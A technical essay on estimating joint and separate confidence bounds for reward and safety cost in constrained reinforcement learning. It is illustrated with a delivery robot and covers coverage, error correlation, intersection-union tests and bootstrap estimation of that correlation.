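# Joint and separate uncertainty estimates for safety and reward in learned agents

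## What the two bounds say and how they go wrong

A learned agent is a program or machine that works out from data how to act, instead of following hand-written rules. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a numerical reward for useful results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. A robot can deliver parcels quickly and damage things on the way, so engineers often keep a second score, called the cost, which measures harm. Nobody knows either score exactly before the agent goes to work, so engineers put a lower bound on the reward and an upper bound on the cost. They usually compute the two bounds separately, but both estimates rely on the same data, and often the same model of the world, so a mistake in one is likely to come with a mistake in the other.

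### The constrained decision problem

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Over one episode, such as a working shift, a policy collects a total reward and runs up a total cost. Both totals vary with luck from one episode to the next. Their expected values are the reward return, R, and the cost return, C. The engineers' problem is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where π stands for the policy and d for the cost limit, the largest cost return at which a policy still counts as safe. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common ways to write the safety condition and count this one among the most popular. Part of its appeal is convenience. Cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so an algorithm can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and train on the difference. But the limit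 applies to an average. A policy with C below d may still exceed d on a bad day, and some of the other conditions in the survey exclude this by requiring every episode, or every single step, to stay within the limit.

Folding harm into the reward can hide unsafe behavior, though keeping one score may seem simpler. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tuned the controller of a small quadrotor for accurate positioning. At first they counted a setting as safe if it positioned the vehicle well enough. Aggressive settings did well on that score, but they also amplify sensor noise, and the search ended in a serious crash. With a separate limit on how fast the vehicle may rotate, the search stopped before it reached unsafe settings.

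The engineers don't know the true R and C, so they have to estimate them from data. The data may come from the agent's own trial episodes or, in the offline version of the problem described in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), only from a fixed set of recordings that some earlier policy produced. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) write both returns as functions of the policy and of the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to the agent's actions. The policy must respect the cost limit under the true dynamics, but the agent has only an estimate of them (its transition model). Any error in that estimate therefore affects both the estimated reward return and the estimated cost return.

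### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building. It earns a point of reward for each parcel and a point of cost for each collision or near miss. Engineers use its logs and a learned model of the building to estimate that a candidate policy has a reward return of 10 per shift and a cost return of 4, against a cost limit of 6. Each estimate has a standard error of 1, so if the engineers repeated the estimation with fresh data, their estimates would typically be off by about 1.

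Suppose that the errors follow the normal curve. A normal error exceeds 1.6449 standard errors in a given direction one time in twenty, which gives these one-sided 95% bounds:

- reward return of at least 10 − 1.6449 = 8.36
- cost return of at most 4 + 1.6449 = 5.64

The bounds are one-sided because the engineers worry only about getting less reward or more harm than they expect. Acting on these unfavourable ends is called pessimism, and acting on the favourable ends would be optimism. The robot passes because 5.64 is below 6.

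The 95% figure describes the procedure that produced the bounds. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* gives the definition that goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman: in repeated sampling, the procedure yields an interval that contains the true value with the stated probability, whatever the true value is. This frequency is called the coverage. If twenty teams each gathered their own data and computed their own bound, about nineteen of the bounds would hold. This does not mean that C has a 95% chance of lying below 5.64, because C is a fixed number that either lies below 5.64 or does not.

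Even that holds only under certain assumptions. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that coverage is a property of a long run of intervals from valid models, and that a model includes many assumptions that nobody writes down. For the robot, these include the assumptions that the errors are normal, the standard error is correct, the logs represent the building, and the engineers did not pick this policy because its estimates happened to look good.

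### Randomness and ignorance

The robot's cost on a single shift might be 1 or 9, depending on who walks through the corridors. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains however many shifts the engineers observe. Their uncertainty about the average cost, C, is epistemic, and data can reduce it. Suppose they averaged the cost over logged shifts, and that cost varied between independent shifts with a standard deviation of 5. Twenty-five shifts would give a standard error of 5/√25 = 1. A hundred would give 0.5, but the cost of single shifts would vary as much as before. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise classifies the shrinking error bar on a rate of random events as ignorance about the rate. The bounds 8.36 and 5.64 reflect only uncertainty about C and do not limit the cost of any one shift.

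However, more data of the same kind does not remove every sort of ignorance. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with an example in which all the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, and a hidden bit fixes the label in another region. The learner can learn nothing about the bit from more examples in the first region, but a single observation from the second reveals it. The same problem arises if the robot's logs never include the east corridor. A thousand more shifts on the usual route would shrink the standard error, but the engineers would learn nothing about what stands in that corridor.

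Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks on the same task and measuring how much they disagree. Young shows that this disagreement can fall to zero while uncertainty remains, which makes bounds based on it too narrow. High disagreement can also mislead. *BCPPO* (2026), a method for training agents under a cost limit, uses several networks, called cost critics, to predict future cost. Their disagreement may come from too little data or from unstable training, so it does not prove that an action is unsafe.

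### Needless timidity and false confidence

Needless timidity means rejecting a policy, or losing reward, because a bound is wider than its stated confidence requires. A narrower bound must still have had the stated coverage and must have led to a better decision. Suppose the true standard error of the robot's cost estimate is still 1, but the engineers use 1.5 to be careful. Their upper bound becomes 4 + 1.6449 × 1.5 = 6.47, and they reject the robot. A bound computed this way holds about 99.3% of the time, although its stated confidence is 95%. Any standard error above 1.22 would have led them to reject the robot.

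Some rejections of safe robots are justified. If the engineers had wanted 99.3% confidence, 6.47 would have been the right bound, and the rejection would have followed from that choice. The bound would also have been right if the standard error had really been 1.5.

False confidence means making a statement that holds less often than its stated probability. Suppose the only change to the example is that the true standard error is 1.5, while the engineers still use 1. They may have treated shifts on the same day as independent when one crowded day affects them all. They compute a bound of 5.64 as before and approve the robot. But that bound is only 1.10 true standard errors above the estimate, so it holds about 86% of the time instead of 95%. The correct bound would have been 6.47, which is above the limit. A single miss is not evidence of false confidence, because a sound 95% bound also fails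 sometimes.

False confidence can also arise when both standard errors are right. Suppose the engineers report, with 95% confidence, that the robot earns a reward of at least 8.36 *and* incurs a cost of at most 5.64. That statement requires both bounds to hold at once, which is called joint coverage. If the two errors are independent, both bounds hold only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, even though each holds 95% of the time.

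### The sign of the error correlation

How often the two bounds fail together depends on the error correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between the reward error and the cost error over imagined repetitions of the data collection. Each error is the estimate minus the truth, so a positive error is an overestimate. ρ is not the correlation between reward and cost on individual shifts.

Suppose the main source of error is the robot's speed. In one repetition, the model makes the robot too fast. It predicts 10 parcels and 4 collisions, but the real robot covers less ground, and the true figures are 9 and 3.6. The model has overestimated both reward and cost. In another repetition, the model makes the robot too slow and underestimates both. The two errors rise and fall together, so ρ is positive.

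If the map is instead the main source of error, the model might miss an obstacle such as a glass partition. The real robot loses time going around the partition and sometimes hits it, so it delivers 9 parcels instead of the predicted 10 and has 5 collisions instead of the predicted 4. The model has overestimated reward and underestimated cost. In another repetition, a sensor fault might put an obstacle on the map where none exists, and both errors would change sign. The two errors still have opposite signs, so ρ is negative.

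The reward bound fails when the reward estimate is more than 1.64 too high, and the cost bound fails when the cost estimate is more than 1.64 too low. Both can fail at once only if the errors have opposite signs, as with the missed partition. For normal errors, the frequencies are as follows.

| ρ | Each bound fails | Both fail together | Both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 5% | 2.5% | 92.5% |
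| 0 | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% |
| +0.8 | 5% | practically never | 90.0% |

A negative ρ therefore makes it somewhat more likely that both bounds hold, because the failures overlap. It also makes the failures worse, because at ρ = −0.8 the robot both delivers less reward and causes more harm than the bounds allow ten times as often as under independence. With a strongly positive ρ, the bounds fail one at a time. A robot with both the lowest reward return and the highest cost return within the bounds (8.36 and 5.64) then fits the data very poorly, so a rule that assumes both values can be too conservative.

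ρ covers only errors that vary between repetitions. If the logs never include the corridor with the partition, every repetition misses it. The reward estimate is then always too high and the cost estimate always too low by the same amounts, and neither the standard errors nor ρ will register the mistake.

### Separate treatment in practice

Most methods ignore the correlation between reward and cost. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) are unusually open about doing so in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent's policy takes a target reward return and a target cost return, but the returns it achieves differ from both targets. To learn how the achieved returns depend on the targets, they use Gaussian processes (GPs), probability models over functions that give a mean and a standard deviation at every input. Their theorem describes the gaps in reward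 and cost with one two-dimensional GP, which allows the gaps to be correlated. They then acknowledge that the two returns "may be correlated", but fit an independent GP to each "for simplicity". Each return gets its own interval, with the same multiplier on its standard deviation. The method keeps only pairs of targets whose upper cost bound respects the limit and, after exploring these, picks the pair with the highest upper reward bound. It is thus pessimistic about cost and optimistic about reward. Despite the simplification, the method met the cost limit in every task of the main experiment.

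Berkenkamp and colleagues also build an interval for each function. Their GP model can represent covariance between performance and safety, but their theory does not cover correlated measurement noise. They still prove that all the intervals hold jointly with a stated probability. The proof relies on a large multiplier, which they call potentially "impractically conservative" for experiments, and for the quadrotor's linear controller they set the multiplier to 2. This suggests that separate intervals can support a joint statement if the engineers accept the extra width.

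Agents that rely on neural networks follow the same pattern. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes separate reward and cost critics as the usual arrangement. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) estimates reward with an ensemble that leans towards low values, and cost with a network that predicts the distribution of outcomes. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds an uncertainty penalty only to the cost and explores optimistically. Vignola and colleagues complain that methods which tighten the cost constraint in proportion to uncertainty often bring "excessive conservatism". Their complaint is about width and would apply even if ρ were zero.

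Independence is attractive mainly because it makes the mathematics easier. Renganathan and Bachman (2026), in *Learning What to Evaluate*, explain that independent GPs are traditional in Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probability model to search for good settings of an expensive system. Under independence, the score for a candidate setting is a product of simple factors. With one objective and one constraint, these are the expected improvement in the objective and the probability that the setting meets the constraint. The score no longer splits this way when the objective and constraint are correlated. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization under Bivariate Gaussian Process*, object that independence "may not hold" in real applications and derive the score for a correlated pair. On a manufacturing problem, their joint model found solutions about as good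 as those of the independent model but took roughly three times as long to compute.

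## Choosing the statement that must hold

Engineers can use the same two estimates to support quite different claims about a policy, and the claims do not all need the same bounds. Suppose the delivery robot must also earn its keep, so the engineers want a reward return of at least 8 per shift. The other figures stay as they were: estimates of 10 for reward and 4 for cost, a standard error of 1 for each, and a cost limit of 6. The engineers might want 95% confidence in any of these statements:

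- The robot is safe, meaning that C is at most 6.
- Both bounds hold at once, so R is at least 8.36 and C is at most 5.64.
- The engineers rarely deploy a policy whose reward return is below 8 or whose cost return is above 6.
- A combined score, R − λC, exceeds some value. The weight λ is the amount of reward that the engineers would give up to avoid one point of cost.

### Safety alone

The claim that the robot is safe concerns one number. The 95% upper bound on cost is 5.64, which is below 6, and the engineers need nothing more. They make no claim about reward, so they have no second quantity to correct for, and the cost bound holds 95% of the time whatever ρ is. (As before, this assumes that they did not pick the policy because its estimates looked good.)

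The burden of proof matters more here than ρ does. Technology companies face the same issue in A/B tests, which compare users who get a new version of a product with users who keep the old one. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rules that Spotify uses. Some of its metrics are guardrails, which pass only if the data show that any decline is smaller than a set margin. Spotify also tests for significant declines, but the paper points out that failing to find one is not evidence that the metric didn't decline.

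Suppose the robot's estimated cost were 7 instead of 4. The estimate would be over the limit of 6, but the 95% lower bound would be 5.36, so the engineers could not show that the robot is unsafe. If they deployed every policy that they could not show to be unsafe, they would deploy a policy with a true cost just above 6 about 95% of the time. Requiring the upper bound to be below 6 would reduce that to at most 5%.

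### Both bounds at once

The 95% bounds 8.36 and 5.64 have a joint coverage of 90.25% if the errors are independent. Without any assumption about ρ, they guarantee only 90%, because their 5% failure rates can add up. The true figure lies between 90% and 95%, depending on how often the bounds fail together. Engineers can guarantee 95% for the pair without knowing ρ by raising the confidence level of each bound to 97.5% (the Bonferroni correction).

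Drug regulators also worry about errors adding up in this way. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes a trial that measures a drug's effect in two independent ways, each with a 2.5% chance of a false favourable result. If success on either measure is enough to conclude that the drug works, the chance of a false conclusion is about 5%. With ten measures it is about 22%, because each measure is another chance for a useless drug to produce a favourable result, and one such result is enough. The guidance has a separate category, co-primary endpoints, for trials in which the drug should succeed on every measure.

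### Deploying only when both tests pass

The engineers may care less about the exact bounds than about not deploying a bad policy. A policy is bad if its reward return is below 8, its cost return is above 6, or both. The engineers deploy a policy only if its lower bound on reward is at least 8 and its upper bound on cost is at most 6. The robot passes both tests, since its lower bound on reward is 8.36 and its upper bound on cost is 5.64.

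Each test can use an ordinary 95% bound. To see why, take a policy that is bad because C is above 6. It passes the cost test only if the upper bound comes out at 6 or less, and therefore below the true cost. A 95% upper bound makes that mistake at most 5% of the time. Deployment requires this mistake and also a pass on the reward test, so

P(deploy) = P(both tests pass) ≤ P(cost test passes) ≤ 5%.

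If the policy is bad because R is below 8, the same argument works with the reward test. If the policy misses both requirements, either argument works. The proof doesn't use ρ and holds for any number of tests.

Berger proved this result in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980; published under the same title in 1982) for a buyer deciding whether to accept a product. Statisticians call the rule an intersection-union test because the bad policies are the union of those that fail on reward and those that fail on cost, while the deployed policies are the intersection of those that pass each test. In Berger's example, upholstery fabric had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. Some of these are averages, others are proportions, and some are probably correlated, so a realistic joint model would be very hard to write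 down, but the buyer needs only a valid test of each property.

Berger also showed that the error rate can come close to 5%. The worst case is a policy that narrowly misses one requirement and easily meets the other. A robot with a cost return just above 6 and a reward return of 12 wrongly passes the cost test 5% of the time and passes the reward test about 99% of the time, so the engineers deploy it nearly 5% of the time.

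A policy that narrowly misses both requirements is much less likely to pass, because it needs two lucky errors at once. That happens 0.25% of the time if the errors are independent and 2.5% of the time at ρ = −0.8. Engineers who loosen the tests for this reason would let through more policies that perform well but are unsafe. If each test passed a borderline policy 22.4% of the time, a policy that narrowly misses both requirements would still get through only 5% of the time under independence, but the robot with a reward return of 12 and a cost return just above 6 would get through about 22% of the time.

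Berger applies a 1952 theorem by the statistician Erich Lehmann to compare the pair of tests with other rules that give the same guarantee. Under certain conditions, which normal errors satisfy, the pair of tests accepts good policies at least as often as any such rule in which better estimates never turn a pass into a failure. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, nevertheless constructed a more powerful test for normal errors with known covariance. By Lehmann's theorem, such a test must pass some pair of estimates and fail another pair that is at least as good on both counts, a decision that a safety team would struggle to defend.

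If both tests pass, the engineers can say that R is at least 8 and C is at most 6, and they will wrongly say this about a bad policy at most 5% of the time. If they instead report the two bounds as a pair, saying that R is at least 8.36 and C is at most 5.64, the guarantee falls to 90% because each bound has only 95% confidence on its own.

Hsu and Berger (1998), in *Stepwise Confidence Intervals without Multiplicity Adjustment for Dose Response and Toxicity Studies*, offer a middle way. In a toxicity study, for example, researchers check the lowest dose first and go on to a higher dose only if they can declare the lower one safe. Engineers can treat cost and reward in the same way:

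1. Compute the 95% upper bound on cost. If it is above 6, report that bound and stop.
2. If it is 6 or less, report that C is at most 6, and then report the 95% lower bound on reward.

For the robot, the report would be that C is at most 6 and R is at least 8.36. The report contains a false statement at most 5% of the time, whatever ρ is. If the true cost is above 6, this can happen only if the cost bound fails, because a false reward bound can appear only after the cost bound has failed. If the true cost is 6 or less, anything the engineers might report about cost is true, so only the reward bound can be wrong. However, the engineers give up the tighter cost bound of 5.64, and they must fix the order of the bounds before they see the data.

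### The price in rejected good policies

A rule that requires two passes rejects more good policies than either test would alone. For example, a policy with a reward return of 10.49 and a cost return of 3.51 is about 2.49 standard errors on the right side of each requirement. This gives it an 80% chance of passing each test (the test's power). If the errors are independent, it passes both only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time.

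ρ does not affect the 5% guarantee, but it does affect how often the policy passes both tests. At ρ = −0.8, the policy passes both about 73% of the time, because data that make it look too slow also tend to make it look too dangerous, so it often fails both tests together. At ρ = +0.8, it passes both about 60% of the time. The robot whose speed the model gets wrong is therefore less likely to pass both tests, since it may fail on cost if the model overestimates its speed and on reward if the model underestimates it.

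Power also matters for safety, because the share of deployed policies that are bad depends on how many good ones pass the test. Suppose the engineers test 100 policies, of which 90 narrowly miss one requirement and 10 are good. They would deploy about 4.5 of the bad ones and, at 64% power, 6.4 of the good ones. About 41% of the deployed policies would then be bad, even though each bad policy had at most a 5% chance of being deployed, as guaranteed.

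To fix this, Schultzberg and colleagues propose correcting the power of each test and leaving its error rate unchanged. If the engineers want to miss a good policy at most 20% of the time, they should plan for each of the two tests to miss it at most 10% of the time. The chance that at least one test misses it is then at most 20%, whatever ρ is. For the policy above, the standard errors would have to shrink by about 15%, which takes roughly 39% more data.

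The problem grows quickly with the number of tests. With ten independent guardrails, each with 80% power, a harmless change passes all of them less than 11% of the time. Spotify's basic rule is to release a change if at least one success metric clearly improves and every guardrail passes. Each guardrail can use the full 5% error rate because all of them must pass, while the success metrics have to share 5% because any one of them is enough. The FDA's two kinds of trial differ in the same way, but here both rules apply within a single decision.

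Schultzberg and colleagues tested their corrections in simulations with five success metrics, five guardrails and four further checks, aiming to release good changes at least 80% of the time. When the metrics were independent, the uncorrected rule released a good change only 25.5% of the time. Correcting the error rates alone raised this to 32.3%, and correcting the power as well raised it to 85.9%. When no success metric had really improved and the guardrails were fine, the uncorrected rule wrongly released the change up to 11.3% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% after both corrections.

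The power correction has to cover the worst case, so it can require more data than necessary. When the simulated metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the corrected rule released good changes 95.2% of the time, well above the target. The paper also considers a method that uses the correlations to estimate how many independent tests a set of metrics is equivalent to. With five success metrics and five guardrails, this method saved little data unless the correlation was strong, but it became much more useful with many correlated metrics. It would probably help little with only one reward and one cost.

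Some experimenters leave a metric out of the guardrails to reduce the amount of data they need. Schultzberg and colleagues object that decision makers often look at the metric anyway, so it still affects the decision but nobody controls the risk. The robot's engineers would have the same problem if they dropped the cost test to save data and then rejected policies whose logs looked alarming.

The requirement to pass every test should also guide the search for candidates. In *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation*, Zhang, Fiez and colleagues (2025) study a process in which a company deploys a new version only after a final A/B test shows that it beats the old one on all metrics. They therefore search for the version most likely to pass it. In the robot's case, a policy with a reward return of 14 and a cost return of 5.5 would almost always pass on reward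 but only about 13% of the time on cost. The policy with returns of 10.49 and 3.51 is a much better candidate, even though its reward is lower.

### A combined score

Engineers can avoid having two tests by combining reward and cost into one score. With λ = 1, the robot's estimated score is 10 − 4 = 6. A single 95% lower bound is enough, with no correction for two quantities. But the engineers now need to know ρ, because the variance of the error in the score is

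σ_R² + λ²σ_C² − 2λρσ_Rσ_C,

where σ_R and σ_C are the standard errors of the reward and cost estimates. When ρ is positive, the two errors partly cancel in the subtraction. For the robot, the lower bound on the score is 4.96 at ρ = +0.8, 3.67 at ρ = 0 and 2.88 at ρ = −0.8.

Suppose the engineers require a score of at least 4. If they subtract the upper bound on cost from the lower bound on reward, they get 8.36 − 5.64, or about 2.71 using the unrounded values, and reject the robot. That calculation is correct only if ρ = −1. If ρ is +0.8, the correct bound is 4.96 and they have rejected the robot needlessly. If they instead assume independence when ρ is −0.8, they will be overconfident, because the bound they report, 3.67, holds only about 89% of the time.

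A policy can have a good score and still be unsafe. A robot with a reward return of 16 and a cost return of 9 has a score of 7, which beats the original robot's estimated 6, but its cost is 50% above the limit. The weight is also difficult to choose. Schultzberg and colleagues say that a company needs long research and broad internal agreement to design a good combined metric, and that such metrics often leave out things that should not get worse. Zhang and colleagues also say that weights are usually hard to set in advance. A combined score makes sense when the engineers would accept more collisions in return for enough parcels. If the cost limit is firm, they need a separate test for it.

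### Reading two theorems together

Researchers often prove one theorem about safety and another about reward, each with its own probability. A reader who relies on both is making a joint claim, even if neither theorem states it. Wachi and colleagues prove two such theorems for an agent that takes a target reward return and a target cost return. Under the assumptions of their safety theorem, there is a probability of at least 1 − Δ that every pair of targets the method tries respects the cost limit, where Δ is the failure probability the user allows. Their near-optimality theorem gives the same bound, at least 1 − Δ, on the probability that the method finds, after enough trials, a pair whose reward return is within a chosen margin of that of the best pair it can safely reach.

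With Δ = 5%, each theorem holds at least 95% of the time, but both are guaranteed to hold together only 1 − 2Δ, or 90%, of the time. The intersection-union argument cannot raise this guarantee to 95%, because the reader is asserting two results, either of which can be false, rather than deciding whether to deploy a policy that might be bad.

The proofs suggest the same total. The safety theorem needs the cost intervals to hold. The near-optimality theorem needs the reward intervals to hold, but its proof also relies on the method having expanded its set of safe targets enough to include the best one, which depends on the cost intervals. A cautious reader might therefore assign a confidence of 1 − 2Δ to near-optimality alone. The confidence in the joint guarantee is no lower, because both conclusions follow whenever both sets of intervals hold.

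A user who wants a 95% joint guarantee can set Δ to 2.5% in both theorems. This widens the intervals only slightly, because the multiplier on each standard deviation grows with the square root of a logarithm of 1/Δ. With 1,000 candidate pairs of targets, the multiplier at the tenth trial rises from 5.48 to 5.60, or about 2%. With Δ at 5%, assuming that the two guarantees are independent would raise the joint guarantee only from 90% to 90.25%. A user who cares only about staying within the cost limit can rely on the safety theorem alone and keep the full 95%.

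The table lists what each statement requires at 95% confidence.

| Statement | Required method | Correction for two quantities | Effect of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy is safe | One 95% upper bound on cost, at or below the limit | None | None |
| Both bounds hold at once | Two 97.5% bounds, or a 95% joint region | Yes | Puts the joint coverage of two 95% bounds between 90% and 95% |
| Engineers rarely deploy a policy that misses either requirement | Two tests at 5%, both of which must pass | None for the error rate, but each test needs more power | Changes how often good policies pass, but not the 5% guarantee |
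| The policy is safe and its reward is at least the stated bound | Cost test first, then a 95% lower bound on reward | None | None for the guarantee |
| The combined score exceeds a value | One 95% lower bound on the score | None | Sets the width of the bound |

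## Measuring whether reward and cost errors move together

The correlation ρ between reward and cost errors affects the bound on a combined score and the chance that a good policy passes both tests. Engineers who care about either need to know why the errors are correlated and how to estimate ρ from their own data.

### Where the link comes from

The errors in reward and cost can have a common cause in at least four places:

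- **A shared transition model.** The engineers may compute both returns by simulating the policy in one learned model of the building.
- **Shared episodes.** If they average reward and cost over the same 25 shifts, and those shifts happened to be long, both averages will be too high.
- **A shared neural network.** As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, train simulated robots from camera images. A single world model predicts how the scene will change, along with the reward and the cost, so a misread image can spoil all three predictions.
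- **A missing variable.** The robots in the same experiments have a narrow field of view, and they cannot always see the goals and obstacles. An unseen obstacle can cause errors in both returns, though, as with the glass partition, it contributes to ρ only if some repetitions of the data collection include it.

The transition model deserves the most attention because it links the reward and cost errors even when the engineers know exactly how much reward and cost each action brings. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023) study this case in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*. Their agent knows the reward and cost functions and learns only how the world responds to its actions, which they describe as the harder part to learn. Any error in its estimated reward and cost returns therefore comes from the transitions.

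### One transition error in two returns

Divide the robot's world into states, and let P be the table of probabilities that the policy takes the robot from one state to another in a single step. Let r and c list the reward and cost of a step in each state. After each step, the episode continues with probability γ. The reward value of a state, V_r, is the expected total reward from that state until the episode ends, and V_c is the same for cost. Each value is what the robot gets now plus what it can expect later:

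V_r = r + γPV_r and V_c = c + γPV_c.

The engineers know r, c and γ but have only an estimate of the transitions, P̂ = P + Δ. If they solve the first equation with P̂ instead of P, they get an estimate V̂_r. Subtracting the true equation gives

V̂_r − V_r = γP̂(V̂_r − V_r) + γΔV_r,

and therefore

V̂_r − V_r = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹ΔV_r.

When Δ is small, replacing P̂ with P on the right changes little. The robot's starting state picks out one row of (I − γP)⁻¹, whose entries d_i are the expected numbers of visits to each state i during an episode. To first order, then,

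error in R ≈ γ Σ_i d_i Σ_j Δ_ij V_r(j)

error in C ≈ γ Σ_i d_i Σ_j Δ_ij V_c(j).

The two lines contain the same γ, visits and transition errors. They differ only in the values that multiply those errors.

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, use an expansion of this kind to find the variance of a single estimated value. They assume that the data contain N_i independent transitions out of each state i. The same algebra, applied to a pair of values, gives

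Cov(error in R, error in C) ≈ γ² Σ_i (d_i² / N_i) Cov_i(V_r, V_c),

where Cov_i is the covariance between the reward value and the cost value of the next state when the robot leaves state i. Using V_r twice gives the variance of the reward error, using V_c twice gives the variance of the cost error, and ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard errors. So ρ is positive if the next states with a higher reward value tend to have a higher cost value as well, and negative if they tend to have a lower one.

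The argument also works for episodes of fixed length. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) writes the difference between a policy's values in two models as a sum of one-step errors. Proofs often then discard the information about ρ. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), for instance, starts from a similar sum but takes absolute values and replaces each one-step error with an upper bound. This is enough to bound the reward and cost errors separately, but it removes the signs of the errors, which ρ depends on.

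### A building with two states

Suppose the delivery robot works in rounds, and in each round the corridors are either clear or crowded. A clear round brings 2.25 points of reward and 0.5 of cost, and a crowded round brings 1 of reward and 2 of cost. A clear round leads to a crowded one with probability 0.10, and a crowded round leads to a clear one with probability 0.15. The shift starts clear and continues after each round with probability 0.8. On average it has five rounds, four clear and one crowded. The reward return is therefore 4 × 2.25 + 1 = 10 and the cost return is 4 × 0.5 + 2 = 4, the same as the estimates in the original example.

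The engineers know everything except the transition probabilities. The table shows the returns they would calculate if they misjudged how often clear corridors become crowded.

| Estimated chance that a clear round leads to a crowded one | Reward return | Cost return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.56 | 3.33 |
| 0.10 (correct) | 10.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.15 | 9.55 | 4.55 |

In the first row, the first-order formula predicts a reward error of +0.50 and a cost error of −0.60, close to the actual +0.56 and −0.67. A model that predicts too few crowds overestimates the reward and underestimates the cost, as with the missed glass partition. With 100 recorded transitions from each state, the standard errors would be about 0.31 for reward and 0.38 for cost. More data would shrink both, but ρ would stay at −1.

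The sign of ρ would change if crowds also meant more parcels. Suppose a clear round earns 1.75 points of reward and a crowded one earns 3, which leaves the reward return at 10. The model that expects too few crowds now underestimates both the reward and cost returns, and ρ is +1.

In real problems, ρ is rarely exactly −1 or +1. With two states, a transition error can only move probability from one to the other, so a single number determines the errors in both reward and cost. With more states, different transition errors can affect reward and cost in different proportions. Estimating r and c from data usually weakens the correlation further. If transition errors caused half the variance of each estimate in the original building example and the rest of the variance were independent, ρ would be −0.5.

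### Luck on a shift and error in an estimate

The correlation between reward and cost across individual shifts (the outcome correlation) is easy to compute, and sometimes it equals ρ. This happens, for example, when the engineers ignore the transition model and average the rewards and costs of n independent shifts. The covariance of the two averages is the single-shift covariance divided by n, and each variance is also divided by n. The n cancels, so the averages have the same correlation as the individual shifts.

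This stops being true once the engineers use a model. In the first version of the two-state building, the outcome correlation is about +0.71, mainly because longer shifts bring more parcels and more collisions, so engineers who average the logged shifts also get a ρ of about +0.71. Engineers who fit the transition probabilities to the same logs get a ρ of −1, because they already know how likely a shift is to continue. Random variation in shift length no longer affects their estimates, and only the errors about crowding remain.

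Mannor and colleagues call the two kinds of variation internal and parametric variance. They illustrate parametric variance with a mail-order company's expected long-run profit from a customer. They split the records of 1.72 million customers into 250 parts, each with about 657,000 observations, and fitted a separate model to each part. The estimates varied around the full-data figure of $28.54 with a standard deviation of $0.97. Averaging over many customers removes the randomness of individual purchases, but not the errors in the estimated probabilities, because every customer's forecast uses the same ones.

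### Collecting the pairs

When the reward and cost estimates are plain averages over episodes, engineers can estimate the correlation ρ between their errors by running the policy for n independent episodes, recording the reward and cost of each, and computing the correlation across the n pairs. This often needs no extra data. For example, Wachi and colleagues, who fitted separate GPs to reward and cost, estimate both returns from sampled trajectories, and engineers could use those trajectories to estimate how the noise in the two measurements is correlated. If engineers measure reward on one set of independent episodes and cost on another, the sampling errors are independent and ρ is zero.

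For model-based estimates, they can resample whole episodes, a form of the bootstrap:

1. Draw n episodes at random from the n in the logs, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Refit the transition model to this resample, together with any learned reward and cost functions, and compute both returns of the same fixed policy.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times and compute the correlation across the 1,000 pairs of returns.

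The engineers must resample whole episodes because the steps within an episode depend on one another. If one crowded day affects several shifts, they should resample whole days. Health economists use the same method to compare a treatment's cost with its effectiveness. *UVB phototherapy in an outpatient setting or at home*, a clinical trial plan, proposes resampling the trial data 1,000 times, calculating the differences in cost and effect each time, and plotting the two together.

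Refitting a large neural network 1,000 times is usually too expensive. Engineers can instead use a set of plausible models, either draws from a posterior distribution (the probabilities that the data assign to different models) or the members of an ensemble:

1. Take one draw or member and compute the policy's reward return and cost return under it.
2. Store the two numbers as a pair.
3. Repeat for the other models and compute the correlation across the pairs.

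Yarden As and colleagues already take most of the steps needed for this measurement. They draw five models from an approximate posterior, simulate the same policy from the same starting state in each, and estimate both reward and cost. They then take the highest reward and the highest cost separately, so the two may come from different models. This suits their aim of exploring optimistically while remaining pessimistic about safety, but it discards the pairing between each model's reward and cost estimates.

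Simulating too few episodes under each model can give ρ the wrong sign. In the two-state building with 100 transitions per state, simulating 100 shifts per model would give a correlation of about +0.33, because random variation in shift length would outweigh the differences between models. With 1,000 shifts per model it would be about −0.51, and with 10,000 about −0.93. Solving for the two values exactly is better where possible, because it avoids this sampling noise.

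The comparison should also use returns rather than the models' disagreement about the next state. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested this disagreement as a warning sign for a simulated robot that could see only part of its surroundings. It correlated only weakly (0.108) with how close the robot was to a collision, and penalising it raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. Wang was not measuring ρ, and limits the conclusion to partly hidden environments with abrupt costs such as collisions. Still, the result suggests that uncertainty about the next state can be a poor guide to uncertainty about harm.

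### Why shuffling destroys the link

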